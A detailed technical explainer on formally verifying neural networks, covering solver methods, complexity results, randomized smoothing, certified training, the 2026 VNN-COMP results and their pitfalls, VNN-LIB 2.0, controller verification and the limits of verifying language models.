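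The order of the splits matters too. On another set of CIFAR-10 questions, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases per question when it used a quick estimate to choose the next neuron. A rule that tried out the most promising neurons before choosing one reduced this to 208,000 and roughly halved the time.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. In the original small network, splitting x2 at 0 lowers the limit on y from 3 to about 2.67 in each half, so proving y ≤ 2.5 would take more splits. This approach can work well for networks with a few inputs, such as the drone networks. An image has too many inputs, since halving every pixel's range once would create 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cases for a 64-by-64 image.

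### Solving for a counterexample

Another approach is to write the network as a set of equations and use a solver to search for an input that leads to a forbidden output. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. Solvers handle the weighted sums easily, but ReLU is difficult because it isn't a single linear equation.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, and engineers have long used them to check ordinary software. Katz and colleagues tried four existing solvers on eight simple questions about the drone networks, with a four-hour limit on each question. Two solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. With 300 ReLU neurons, a solver that tries every combination of states must check 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

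Their own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight questions, taking at most 93 seconds for any of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems, by letting neurons break the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairing them. In outline, a search for y > 1.5 in the original small network might go like this:

1. Start with every value at 0. The output is too low, so raise the first neuron's output to 1.6.
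2. That neuron's total, z1, is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. Raise z1 to 1.6 by setting x1 to 1 and x2 to 0.6.
3. Now z2 is 0.4, but the second neuron's output is still 0. Raise it to 0.4.
4. Every rule holds and y is 2, so (1, 0.6) is a counterexample.

The search never had to split on a neuron. Reluplex does so only after repairing the neuron several times, and it tightens the limits on other neurons as it goes. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often fixed the state of all the others. They proved that none of the 42 networks they checked would output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. They also found a counterexample to a different property, which confirmed a fault that had appeared in simulations. Reluplex ran out of time on some questions.

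If an SMT solver finds that two conditions, such as z1 ≥ 0 and z3 ≤ 0, can't both hold, it can skip every later case that combines them. The verifier NeuralSAT uses this technique, known as conflict-driven clause learning.

Mixed-integer programming is an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applied it to neural networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding that represents each neuron's state with a variable b, which is 0 if the neuron is active and 1 if it isn't. For a neuron in the small network with total z and output h, the conditions are

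h − s = z, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0

h ≤ 2(1 − b), s ≤ 2b

If b is 0, s must be 0, so h = z. If b is 1, h must be 0 and s makes up the difference between h and z. The 2s are the limits on the size of z. Larger numbers would also be correct but would make the search slower.

The solver first allows b to be a fraction. Adding the two conditions in the second line gives h + s ≤ 2, and since s = h − z, this means h ≤ 0.5z + 1, which is the line from the hand proof. The solver then splits on b = 0 and b = 1, so mixed-integer programming is itself a form of branch and bound. The approaches also work well together. Ladner and colleagues report that, for smaller networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN uses α-CROWN to find tight limits and then solves an integer program.

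### Following a whole set through the network

Some verifiers track the set of possible values layer by layer, then check whether the final set touches the forbidden region.

The simplest useful shape is a zonotope, which consists of a centre and several directions, each with a coefficient that can vary from −1 to 1. In the small network, the possible pairs (z1, z2) are

x1 × (1, 1) + x2 × (1, −1)

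This is a square standing on one corner, with vertices at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Separate ranges for z1 and z2 would give the upright square around it, which has twice the area and includes the impossible point (2, 2).

Weighted sums turn a zonotope into another zonotope without any error, but ReLU folds the shape, and the result usually isn't a zonotope. The verifier therefore encloses it in a slightly larger one. It replaces each unstable neuron's output with 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is a new coefficient from −1 to 1 that covers the gap between two parallel lines. The output then becomes

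y = x1 + 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as CROWN's. Kaulen and colleagues describe two verifiers, CORA and PyRAT, that use zonotopes.

A star set also has a centre and directions, but it can constrain its coefficients with any set of linear inequalities, so a verifier can cut the set exactly. The half of the tilted square where z1 ≥ 0 is a triangle, which no zonotope can represent because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. A star set can represent it by adding the inequality x1 + x2 ≥ 0.

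An exact analysis cuts the set wherever a neuron changes state and follows every piece. This gives the precise set of possible outputs and can also identify all the inputs that violate a property instead of just one, which helps an engineer see how serious a problem is. The number of pieces can double with every unstable neuron, so tools such as NNV and nnenum try approximate sets before exact ones.

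### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them, but most researchers believe that none exists.

The proof shows how to build a network that represents a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

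1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

This is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The results for 50 clauses add up to 50 only if the choice satisfies them all. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach 50 would therefore solve the puzzle.

Sälzer and Lange found two gaps in the proof and repaired both, so the conclusion still holds. The original construction didn't fully prevent fractional inputs from producing false solutions, and the proof didn't show that a counterexample never needs too many digits to write down. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It becomes easy if the number of ReLUs is fixed. With ten ReLUs, a verifier has to solve at most 1,024 linear problems.

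The result concerns the search for a counterexample. Proving that a property holds for all inputs is coNP-complete, and complexity theorists suspect that some true properties have no short, easily checked proof. This explains why proofs can be far larger than counterexamples.

Later work has ruled out several possible escapes.

- **Accepting an approximate answer.** *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even estimating the worst-case output to within a small fixed error can be NP-hard, for networks with only four neurons per layer that run repeatedly on their own output.
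- **Using only a few inputs.** *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, a small number of inputs doesn't limit the difficulty in the way one might hope. The power of the network's size in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs.
- **Avoiding specially constructed weights.** In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added a little random noise to every parameter, which might have destroyed the delicate structure of the puzzle networks. Under a standard assumption, no exact verifier is fast on average for all such networks.

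Other security questions are harder still. A backdoor is a hidden pattern, or trigger, that makes a network misbehave whenever it appears in the input. Looking for one means checking whether any single trigger works on every image in a set, so each candidate trigger requires its own verification problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that one version of this task is one level above robustness in the standard hierarchy of computational difficulty. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which theorists consider unlikely, no method can settle the task with a reasonable number of robustness checks.

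These statements all concern the worst case, so they don't show that the hospital's network is hard to verify. Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem doesn't cover typical trained networks. On the drone networks, Reluplex never came close to splitting on all 300 neurons. In practice, every complete verifier will run out of time on some questions, and nobody can reliably predict which ones from the network's size alone. A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every question only if it has unlimited time, so a buyer should ask how many questions it settled within a stated time limit.

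### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the hard problem of analyzing the original network directly by building a new classifier from it. This smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a tight robustness guarantee for the smoothed classifier.

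Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) states the guarantee as follows: the smoothed classifier's label can't change if the image moves by less than

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

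Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its centre. The runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − pA, and substituting that value gives the simpler formula R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.5 and pA is at least 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16.

The proof works because the noisy copies of a slightly altered image largely overlap with those of the original, so the network's outputs for the two groups can't differ much. With these numbers, an attacker who moves the image by 0.5 can lower the probability of the original label from 99% to 91% at worst. The probability can't fall to 50%, where another label might win, until the image moves by 1.16. Differential privacy uses noise in a similar way to make two datasets hard to tell apart.

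Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by sampling. If the network labels all 688 noisy copies "pneumonia", the hospital can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99. The certificate is therefore statistical, and at this confidence level up to one in 1,000 could rest on an estimate that was too high. Extra sampling soon brings diminishing returns. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would only rise to about 1.9.

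Unlike in the earlier examples, the radius here is measured in l2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 on a 64-by-64 X-ray covers every change of up to 4 shades out of 255 per pixel, as well as turning one pixel from black to white. On a 224-by-224 colour photograph, the same radius doesn't cover a change of one shade in every pixel. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only this round region, though researchers have developed versions for other shapes.

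Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any design and can handle much larger networks than exact methods. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on that dataset.

Smoothing requires many runs of the network for every prediction, and the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that used the original network to save time would have no guarantee. More noise gives a larger radius for the same pA, but it also hides detail. A σ of 0.5 is half the full range from black to white, and a faint shadow on a lung could easily disappear. The original network must also be able to classify noisy images, which usually means training it on them. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing, which avoids full retraining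 by cleaning up each noisy copy before it goes into the network.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Developers can also build verification into training. In certified training, the program computes limits on the network's outputs that hold for every allowed change to a training image, then adjusts the parameters to improve the worst case within those limits.

Suppose an X-ray's pneumonia score is 1.2 points higher than its score for "no pneumonia". Ordinary training would count this as a good result. Bound propagation might show only that, for changes to the X-ray within r, the difference lies between −0.5 and 2.9. Certified training calculates the loss as if the difference were −0.5, so it keeps adjusting the network until the lower limit is safely above zero. The limits come from simple arithmetic, so the program can compute their gradients in the usual way.

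Training has to compute bounds for every image in every step, so speed matters more than precision. Xu and colleagues note that fast bound propagation is especially useful for training, although many people considered it too loose for complete verification. CORA can train networks with zonotopes, processing whole batches on a graphics processor.

Certified training trains a network to be provably robust under the verifier's own calculation, so verification methods that need little computation are much more likely to succeed afterwards. Adversarial training instead improves the network's response to particular attacked images. It made the digit classifier in the earlier table fairly robust, but CROWN could prove this for only 1% of the images.

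The network usually becomes less accurate on ordinary images, partly because the limits are loose. In the small network, y never exceeds 2, but simple ranges allow 4, so training would penalise the network for outputs it can't produce. Accuracy also falls because the easiest way to tighten the limits is to make neurons stable. Adding 2 to z1, for instance, would keep it from being negative, so the verifier wouldn't need to split on it. But that neuron would then only pass on a weighted sum, and a network needs neurons that change state to tell complicated images apart.

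The loss of accuracy grows with the radius. In research up to 2024, networks trained to withstand changes of 8 shades out of 255 on CIFAR-10 typically labelled only about half of the unaltered images correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 90%. Networks trained for changes of 2 shades labelled closer to 80% correctly. Song and colleagues found that certified training can also weaken privacy by making membership inference easier.

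A developer has to choose the radius before training, and a network trained for a small radius may be impossible to certify for a larger one. A hospital that wants proofs should therefore specify the changes it cares about when it orders the network, because a verifier can't make a trained network more robust.

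## Which verifiers exist, and how large a network can they handle?

Research groups have built these methods into more than a dozen verifiers. The best can prove properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but they fail on many questions about networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters. Difficulty depends much more on which inputs can change and what kinds of calculation the network uses than on how many parameters it has.

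### The main tools

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, handles the widest range of networks. It adds branch and bound to a separate library, auto_LiRPA, which does the bound propagation on a graphics processor. According to Ladner and colleagues, auto_LiRPA accepts convolutional networks (a standard design for images), recurrent networks and transformers, and it supports many functions besides ReLU. A developer who only needs bounds, for certified training for example, can use auto_LiRPA alone.

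Marabou is the successor to Reluplex and also uses SMT solving. It suits small networks whose specifications combine many logical conditions. Its developers did not enter it in the 2026 verification competition, so there is no recent like-for-like comparison with the other tools.

NeuralSAT combines clause learning with bounds that are fast to compute. Its developers say it needs no tuning, which is useful because α,β-CROWN has many settings and poor choices can make it much slower.

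PyRAT, from the French public research organisation CEA, tracks zonotopes through convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. Unlike the other tools here, it is closed source, but CEA offers academics a free licence for research.

NNV and CORA run in MATLAB, which is commercial software, and can analyse a network on its own or as the controller of a machine. NNV also accepts networks that classify videos or label every pixel of an image, for example to outline a tumour. Its Python successor, n2v, works directly with PyTorch and uses a free solver. nnenum tracks star sets through a network using ordinary CPUs, and is mainly for ReLU networks.

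| Tool | Main method | Good for | Commercial or closed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, branch and bound | Large networks and unusual designs | Gurobi for some questions |
| Marabou | SMT solving | Small networks, complex logical conditions | Gurobi optional |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bounds | Use without tuning | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | Many designs, including transformers | The tool itself is closed source |
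| NNV | Star sets | Video, pixel labelling, controllers | MATLAB |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes | PyTorch users who need free software | None |
| CORA | Zonotopes | Controllers, certified training | MATLAB |
| nnenum | Star sets | ReLU networks without a graphics processor | Gurobi optional |

A regulator could use n2v or nnenum to repeat a proof without buying anything, but both settled far fewer questions than the leading tools in the 2026 competition.

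### How the competition works

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Kaulen and colleagues list seven tools in the 2025 results, and the 2026 results cover thirteen. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon computers. Each team picks one of three machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer virtual processors but add a graphics processor. Networks come as ONNX files and specifications as VNN-LIB files, so every tool is tested on the same problems.

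Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A right answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, with no bonus for speed. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and running out of time earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guesses are right more than 94% of the time.

The questions come in sets called benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. The competition's main track, called the regular track, had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions in 2026, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table gives results for selected tools.

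| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
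| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, was a newcomer that its developers wrote with an AI coding tool. NeuralSAT would have scored higher without its wrong answers on two benchmarks.

### What the scores show about the questions

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the questions, which sounds as if verification is nearly a solved problem. The result for SuperSimple suggests another explanation. This deliberately minimal tool runs one standard attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It never splits a question into cases, and it ran without a graphics processor, yet it settled 46% of the questions. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, built it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

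More than half of SuperSimple's answers came from a single benchmark, which has 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple answered 149 of 150 questions, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. Overall, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Much of the benefit of a sophisticated verifier is therefore the ability to prove harder properties.

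The participants also help choose the questions. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it. Tool developers propose many of the benchmarks too, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to create seven of the 24. This doesn't mean that the questions favour its tool, because the team made several of its benchmarks harder for everyone by removing questions that basic CROWN could answer. But participants have little reason to vote for networks that their tools can't read. The 94% therefore applies to questions that researchers considered worth attempting, and it may be a poor guide to the questions a hospital would ask.

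The teams also choose their tools' settings, often separately for each benchmark. A hospital with a new network would have to find good settings itself. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

Three benchmarks show that a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The first uses ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. The second uses VGG-16, an image classifier, and the third uses two small vision transformers, which apply the design behind most language models to images.

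| | ACAS Xu | VGG-16 | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters per network | 13,000 | 138 million | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Inputs | 5 | 150,528 | 3,072 |
| Questions | 186 | 18 | 200 |
| Time limit per question | 116 seconds | 20 minutes on average | 100 seconds |
| Settled by α,β-CROWN | 186 | 18 | 123 |
| Settled by PyRAT | 186 | 15 | 70 |

The ACAS Xu questions originally took between seconds and days to answer, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and vibecheck each answered all 186 questions within the time limit, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Many of the proofs took about two seconds. The networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input ranges works well.

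VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Some allow changes to only one pixel, and others to every pixel. The work grows with the number of unstable neurons, the ones that an allowed change could switch on or off. About three-quarters of VGG-16's parameters are in a single layer that computes weighted sums, which take time and memory but don't create cases to split.

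Suppose a first-layer neuron takes 27 input values, each with a weight of 0.2, and its total for the original image is 0.03. If an attacker can change one value by up to 0.01, the total stays between 0.028 and 0.032, so the neuron stays on and the verifier can treat it exactly. If the attacker can change all 27 values by up to 0.01, the total can be anywhere from −0.024 to 0.084, so the neuron becomes unstable. The second case is harder to verify, even though the network and the size of each change are the same.

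The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and the questions allow each pixel to change by only one shade out of 255. Even so, α,β-CROWN settled only 62% of the questions. On a similar benchmark of convolutional networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 80% of 200 questions within the same time limit. Transformers are harder partly because they multiply calculated values together and use exponentials. Splitting a transformer into cases, unlike splitting a ReLU network, still leaves curves that a verifier can only approximate with straight lines.

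The benchmark also excludes images that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust and images for which an attack had found a counterexample, which leaves the harder cases. Its networks are simplified too, with a standard component replaced by one that is easier to verify. The 62% therefore applies only to these harder images and simplified networks, not to all images or to ordinary vision transformers.

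ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions and received full marks, although it settled only 49 of the 200 questions about convolutional networks. The transformer result needs a separate check before anyone relies on it, because false proofs could go undetected. Few of the transformer questions are likely to have a counterexample that a rival tool could find, and the benchmark's creators warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

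Other benchmarks also show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Another benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most or all of which can only be +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

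### Networks trained to be provable

Certified training makes verification easier, but checking the resulting networks can still take a lot of computation. For a 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten categories, while TinyImageNet images are 64 by 64 and fall into 200. Each network has seven layers, and the wide versions have more neurons per layer.

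| Images and radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, r = 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, r = 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
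| TinyImageNet, r = 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. Those checks alone used about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

The timeouts also make it hard to say which network is better. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, 66% compared with 60%. But if every image that timed out is robust, the true figures are about 73% for the standard network and 75% for the wide one. So the wide network might be more robust but harder to verify. A buyer comparing certified accuracies also needs the timeout rates.

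At the larger radius, α,β-CROWN had few timeouts but certified only about a third of the images. The networks misclassified more than 40% of the unaltered images, an error rate few hospitals would accept even with proofs of robustness.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

A verifier can only check properties written in a format it accepts. Until 2026, the standard format was version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, which described one network with one input array and one output array. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 had no formally defined grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the language.

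Version 1.0 could not directly compare two runs of a network. Suppose a hospital has a network that calculates a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and wants the risk never to fall as age rises. A counterexample needs two patients with the same blood pressure, where the older one gets the lower score. In version 2.0, the core of the specification could look like this:

```
(declare-network younger
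  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network older
  (equal-to younger)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (< X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

X and U describe the two patients, with age in position 0 and blood pressure in position 1. Y and V are their risk scores. The "equal-to" line specifies that both declarations refer to the same network. A complete file would also give the version number and limit each input to a realistic range.

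Under version 1.0, people handled such questions by merging two copies of the network into one large ONNX file. The verifier then checked a file that nobody would use in practice, and it couldn't easily detect that the two halves were identical. Under version 2.0, the verifier can read the original file and reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

Version 2.0 also lets a specification do the following:

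- compare networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining
- set conditions on several inputs or outputs, such as an X-ray together with a patient's records
- set conditions on values inside the network
- state whether the numbers are 32-bit, 64-bit or another type, or allow the verifier to treat them as exact.

The language allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not functions such as sine. Developers who need such functions must build them into the network, as was done for a benchmark on electricity grids.

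Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track came in both the old and new formats. Four benchmarks in the smaller extended track used only the new format. One of these tested whether collision-avoidance networks satisfy monotonicity properties like the one in the risk example, and α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NNV and vibecheck found counterexamples to all 50. Another used the feature for networks with matching structure. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and refuted the other four, but only three other tools proved or refuted any.

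Even a VNN-LIB 2.0 file identifies inputs by their position in an array and uses their values after any scaling. If ages from 20 to 100 are scaled to numbers from 0 to 1, a rule about patients over 60 has to use 0.5. If the developer gets this conversion wrong, the verifier can produce a valid proof of the wrong property. Vehicle, an open-source specification language, lets people write the rule in its original terms and translates it into queries for a verifier. It can also turn the rule into a loss function, so developers can train the network to follow it. After a successful check, Vehicle can pass the result to a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. An engineer can then use that result in a proof about the larger system.

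### Networks that control machines

A proof about one decision may not be enough for a network that controls a car or an aircraft. Each decision changes the machine's position and speed, which become the inputs to the next decision. A verifier therefore has to follow every possible state through many rounds of the network's decisions and the resulting motion.

Small errors in the bounds build up. If each round makes the set of possible states 1% wider than it should be, the set is about 1.6 times too wide after 50 rounds and 145 times too wide after 500. A harmless system can then appear able to reach dangerous states.

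*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems of this kind: CORA, which also takes part in VNN-COMP, CROWN-Reach, which builds on auto_LiRPA, immrax and JuliaReach. The event doesn't rank them. In one problem, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car that suddenly brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and runs every tenth of a second. All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds, and each took about three seconds or less.

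A four-rotor drone was much harder to verify. The tools had to prove that it reaches a target height and stays near it. CORA did this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 groups and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only after its developers made the range of starting positions and speeds a hundred times narrower.

Nobody solved a problem in which one spacecraft docks with another, although the controller has only two hidden layers and its simulated flights looked safe. The speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance between the spacecraft, which is hard for the tools to handle. The controllers in all 12 problems have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, making them far smaller than many networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation.

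The way a network is trained can also greatly affect how hard it is to verify. In a robot navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. JuliaReach could verify only the controller trained on sets.

Engineers also need to know whether a verifier's model matches the real machine, because the result can depend on it. On a pendulum-balancing problem, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller meets its specification. immrax found a violation because it modeled the controller as reacting continuously, whereas the other three modeled it as updating every 0.05 seconds.

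### What has been verified of language models

By late 2026, researchers had proved narrow properties of small or modified language models. The language benchmark in the 2026 competition covers only a small classifier that works on a language model's output. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the benchmark reduces that list to 30 numbers. The classifier then decides, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot.

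For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the lists for all of its generated rephrasings. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in that box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. Neither a proof nor a counterexample directly shows how the whole system will respond to text, because a new rephrasing may fall outside the box and a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence.

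*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further by checking complete language models. One test used 100 inputs of eight tokens each on BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The allowed changes apply to the numbers that represent the tokens, so they don't correspond directly to changes in wording.

The same work also tested whether it could prove that the most likely next token from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would stay the same, using 50 samples at each radius. Analysing all 50,257 possible tokens in detail would take too much computation, so the method checks 20 leading candidates directly and covers the rest with a general limit on how quickly the model's outputs can change. In one set of 50 samples, 25 passed the direct check but failed the general one because its limit was too loose. Tighter limits might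 let the method handle larger changes.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model to make it easier to verify. A short symbolic program replaces one mechanism, which handles quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2. The paper then proves several properties of the modified model on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, but states that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

A deployed chatbot is much harder to verify. The Llama 3 model from the Opacus tests has about 65 times as many parameters as this GPT-2, and the largest models are far bigger. The number of possible prompts is another obstacle. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of just eight tokens, and real conversations can contain thousands of tokens. A chatbot also feeds each token it produces back into the network, so verifying a whole answer involves the same build-up of errors as verifying a controller.

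Writing the specification may be the hardest part. A developer can write "this token scores higher than that one" as an inequality, but nobody knows how to write "the answer contains no dangerous medical advice" as one. No current verifier can prove such a property for a deployed chatbot. A more modest use, proposed with the sentence benchmark, is to have a small verified classifier screen requests before they reach the language model. The proof would cover the classifier's decisions inside the chosen boxes, but not the chatbot's answers.

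## Can a verifier's answer be trusted?

A user can check a counterexample by running the network on the input that the verifier found. When the verifier concludes that no counterexample exists, it usually outputs only "unsat", and the user has to trust the program. The methods behind the main verifiers are sound in theory, but their implementations can contain bugs, call a faulty solver or round a number in the wrong direction.

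VNN-COMP has the same problem, because nobody knows the right answer to most of its questions in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the counterexample, and if it works, the tool that reported a proof was wrong. The organisers count a proof as correct if no tool submits a working counterexample.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer in the regular track, according to Ladner and colleagues.

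| Tool | Wrong answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54), three other benchmarks (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distorted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

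These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. The results fit this explanation. Agate gave 661 wrong answers on the 662 false properties in the sentence benchmark, and the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples on any benchmark. A hospital would notice an invalid counterexample as soon as it ran the network on that input.

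ACT's errors matter more because of its unconfirmed proofs for the vision transformers. On ACAS Xu it found 46 of the 47 real counterexamples, so at least two of its three wrong answers were on true properties, where the only possible mistake is an invalid counterexample. On the distorted digits, ACT was right about all 64 true properties and wrong about seven of the eight false ones. This pattern could result from reporting proofs too readily or from writing out invalid counterexamples.

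### Why the count misses false proofs

A low error count does not show that a verifier's proofs are sound. SobolBox, for example, runs the network on many inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a proof if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and found two wrong answers. On the image generators, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. SobolBox did not prove those properties, though some or all of them may be true.

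*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more serious failure by Marabou in 2023. Marabou reported proofs of every property in the vision transformer benchmark. No participant could refute any of the properties, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose a mistake. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

A user should also check which mode of a tool produced an answer. NNV and n2v, for example, include a statistical method that can handle larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

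### How rounding changes an answer

Many proofs treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, and just above 16 the gap between neighbouring values is about 0.000002. Suppose a verifier proves that the pneumonia score is 16.0000005 and the other score is 16. The hospital's computer stores both as 16, so the scores tie even though the verifier proved that the pneumonia score is higher.

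The order of the additions matters too. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, which gives

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and may add the pieces in a different order than an ordinary processor would. The same network can therefore return slightly different scores on two machines.

The verifier's own calculations also have this problem. A carefully built tool rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the true value stays between them. PyRAT's developers say it handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors. In the 2026 competition it ran on a machine with a graphics processor, so that assurance may not cover all its results there. Even correctly rounded limits apply to the exact formula, which may differ from the calculation the hospital runs.

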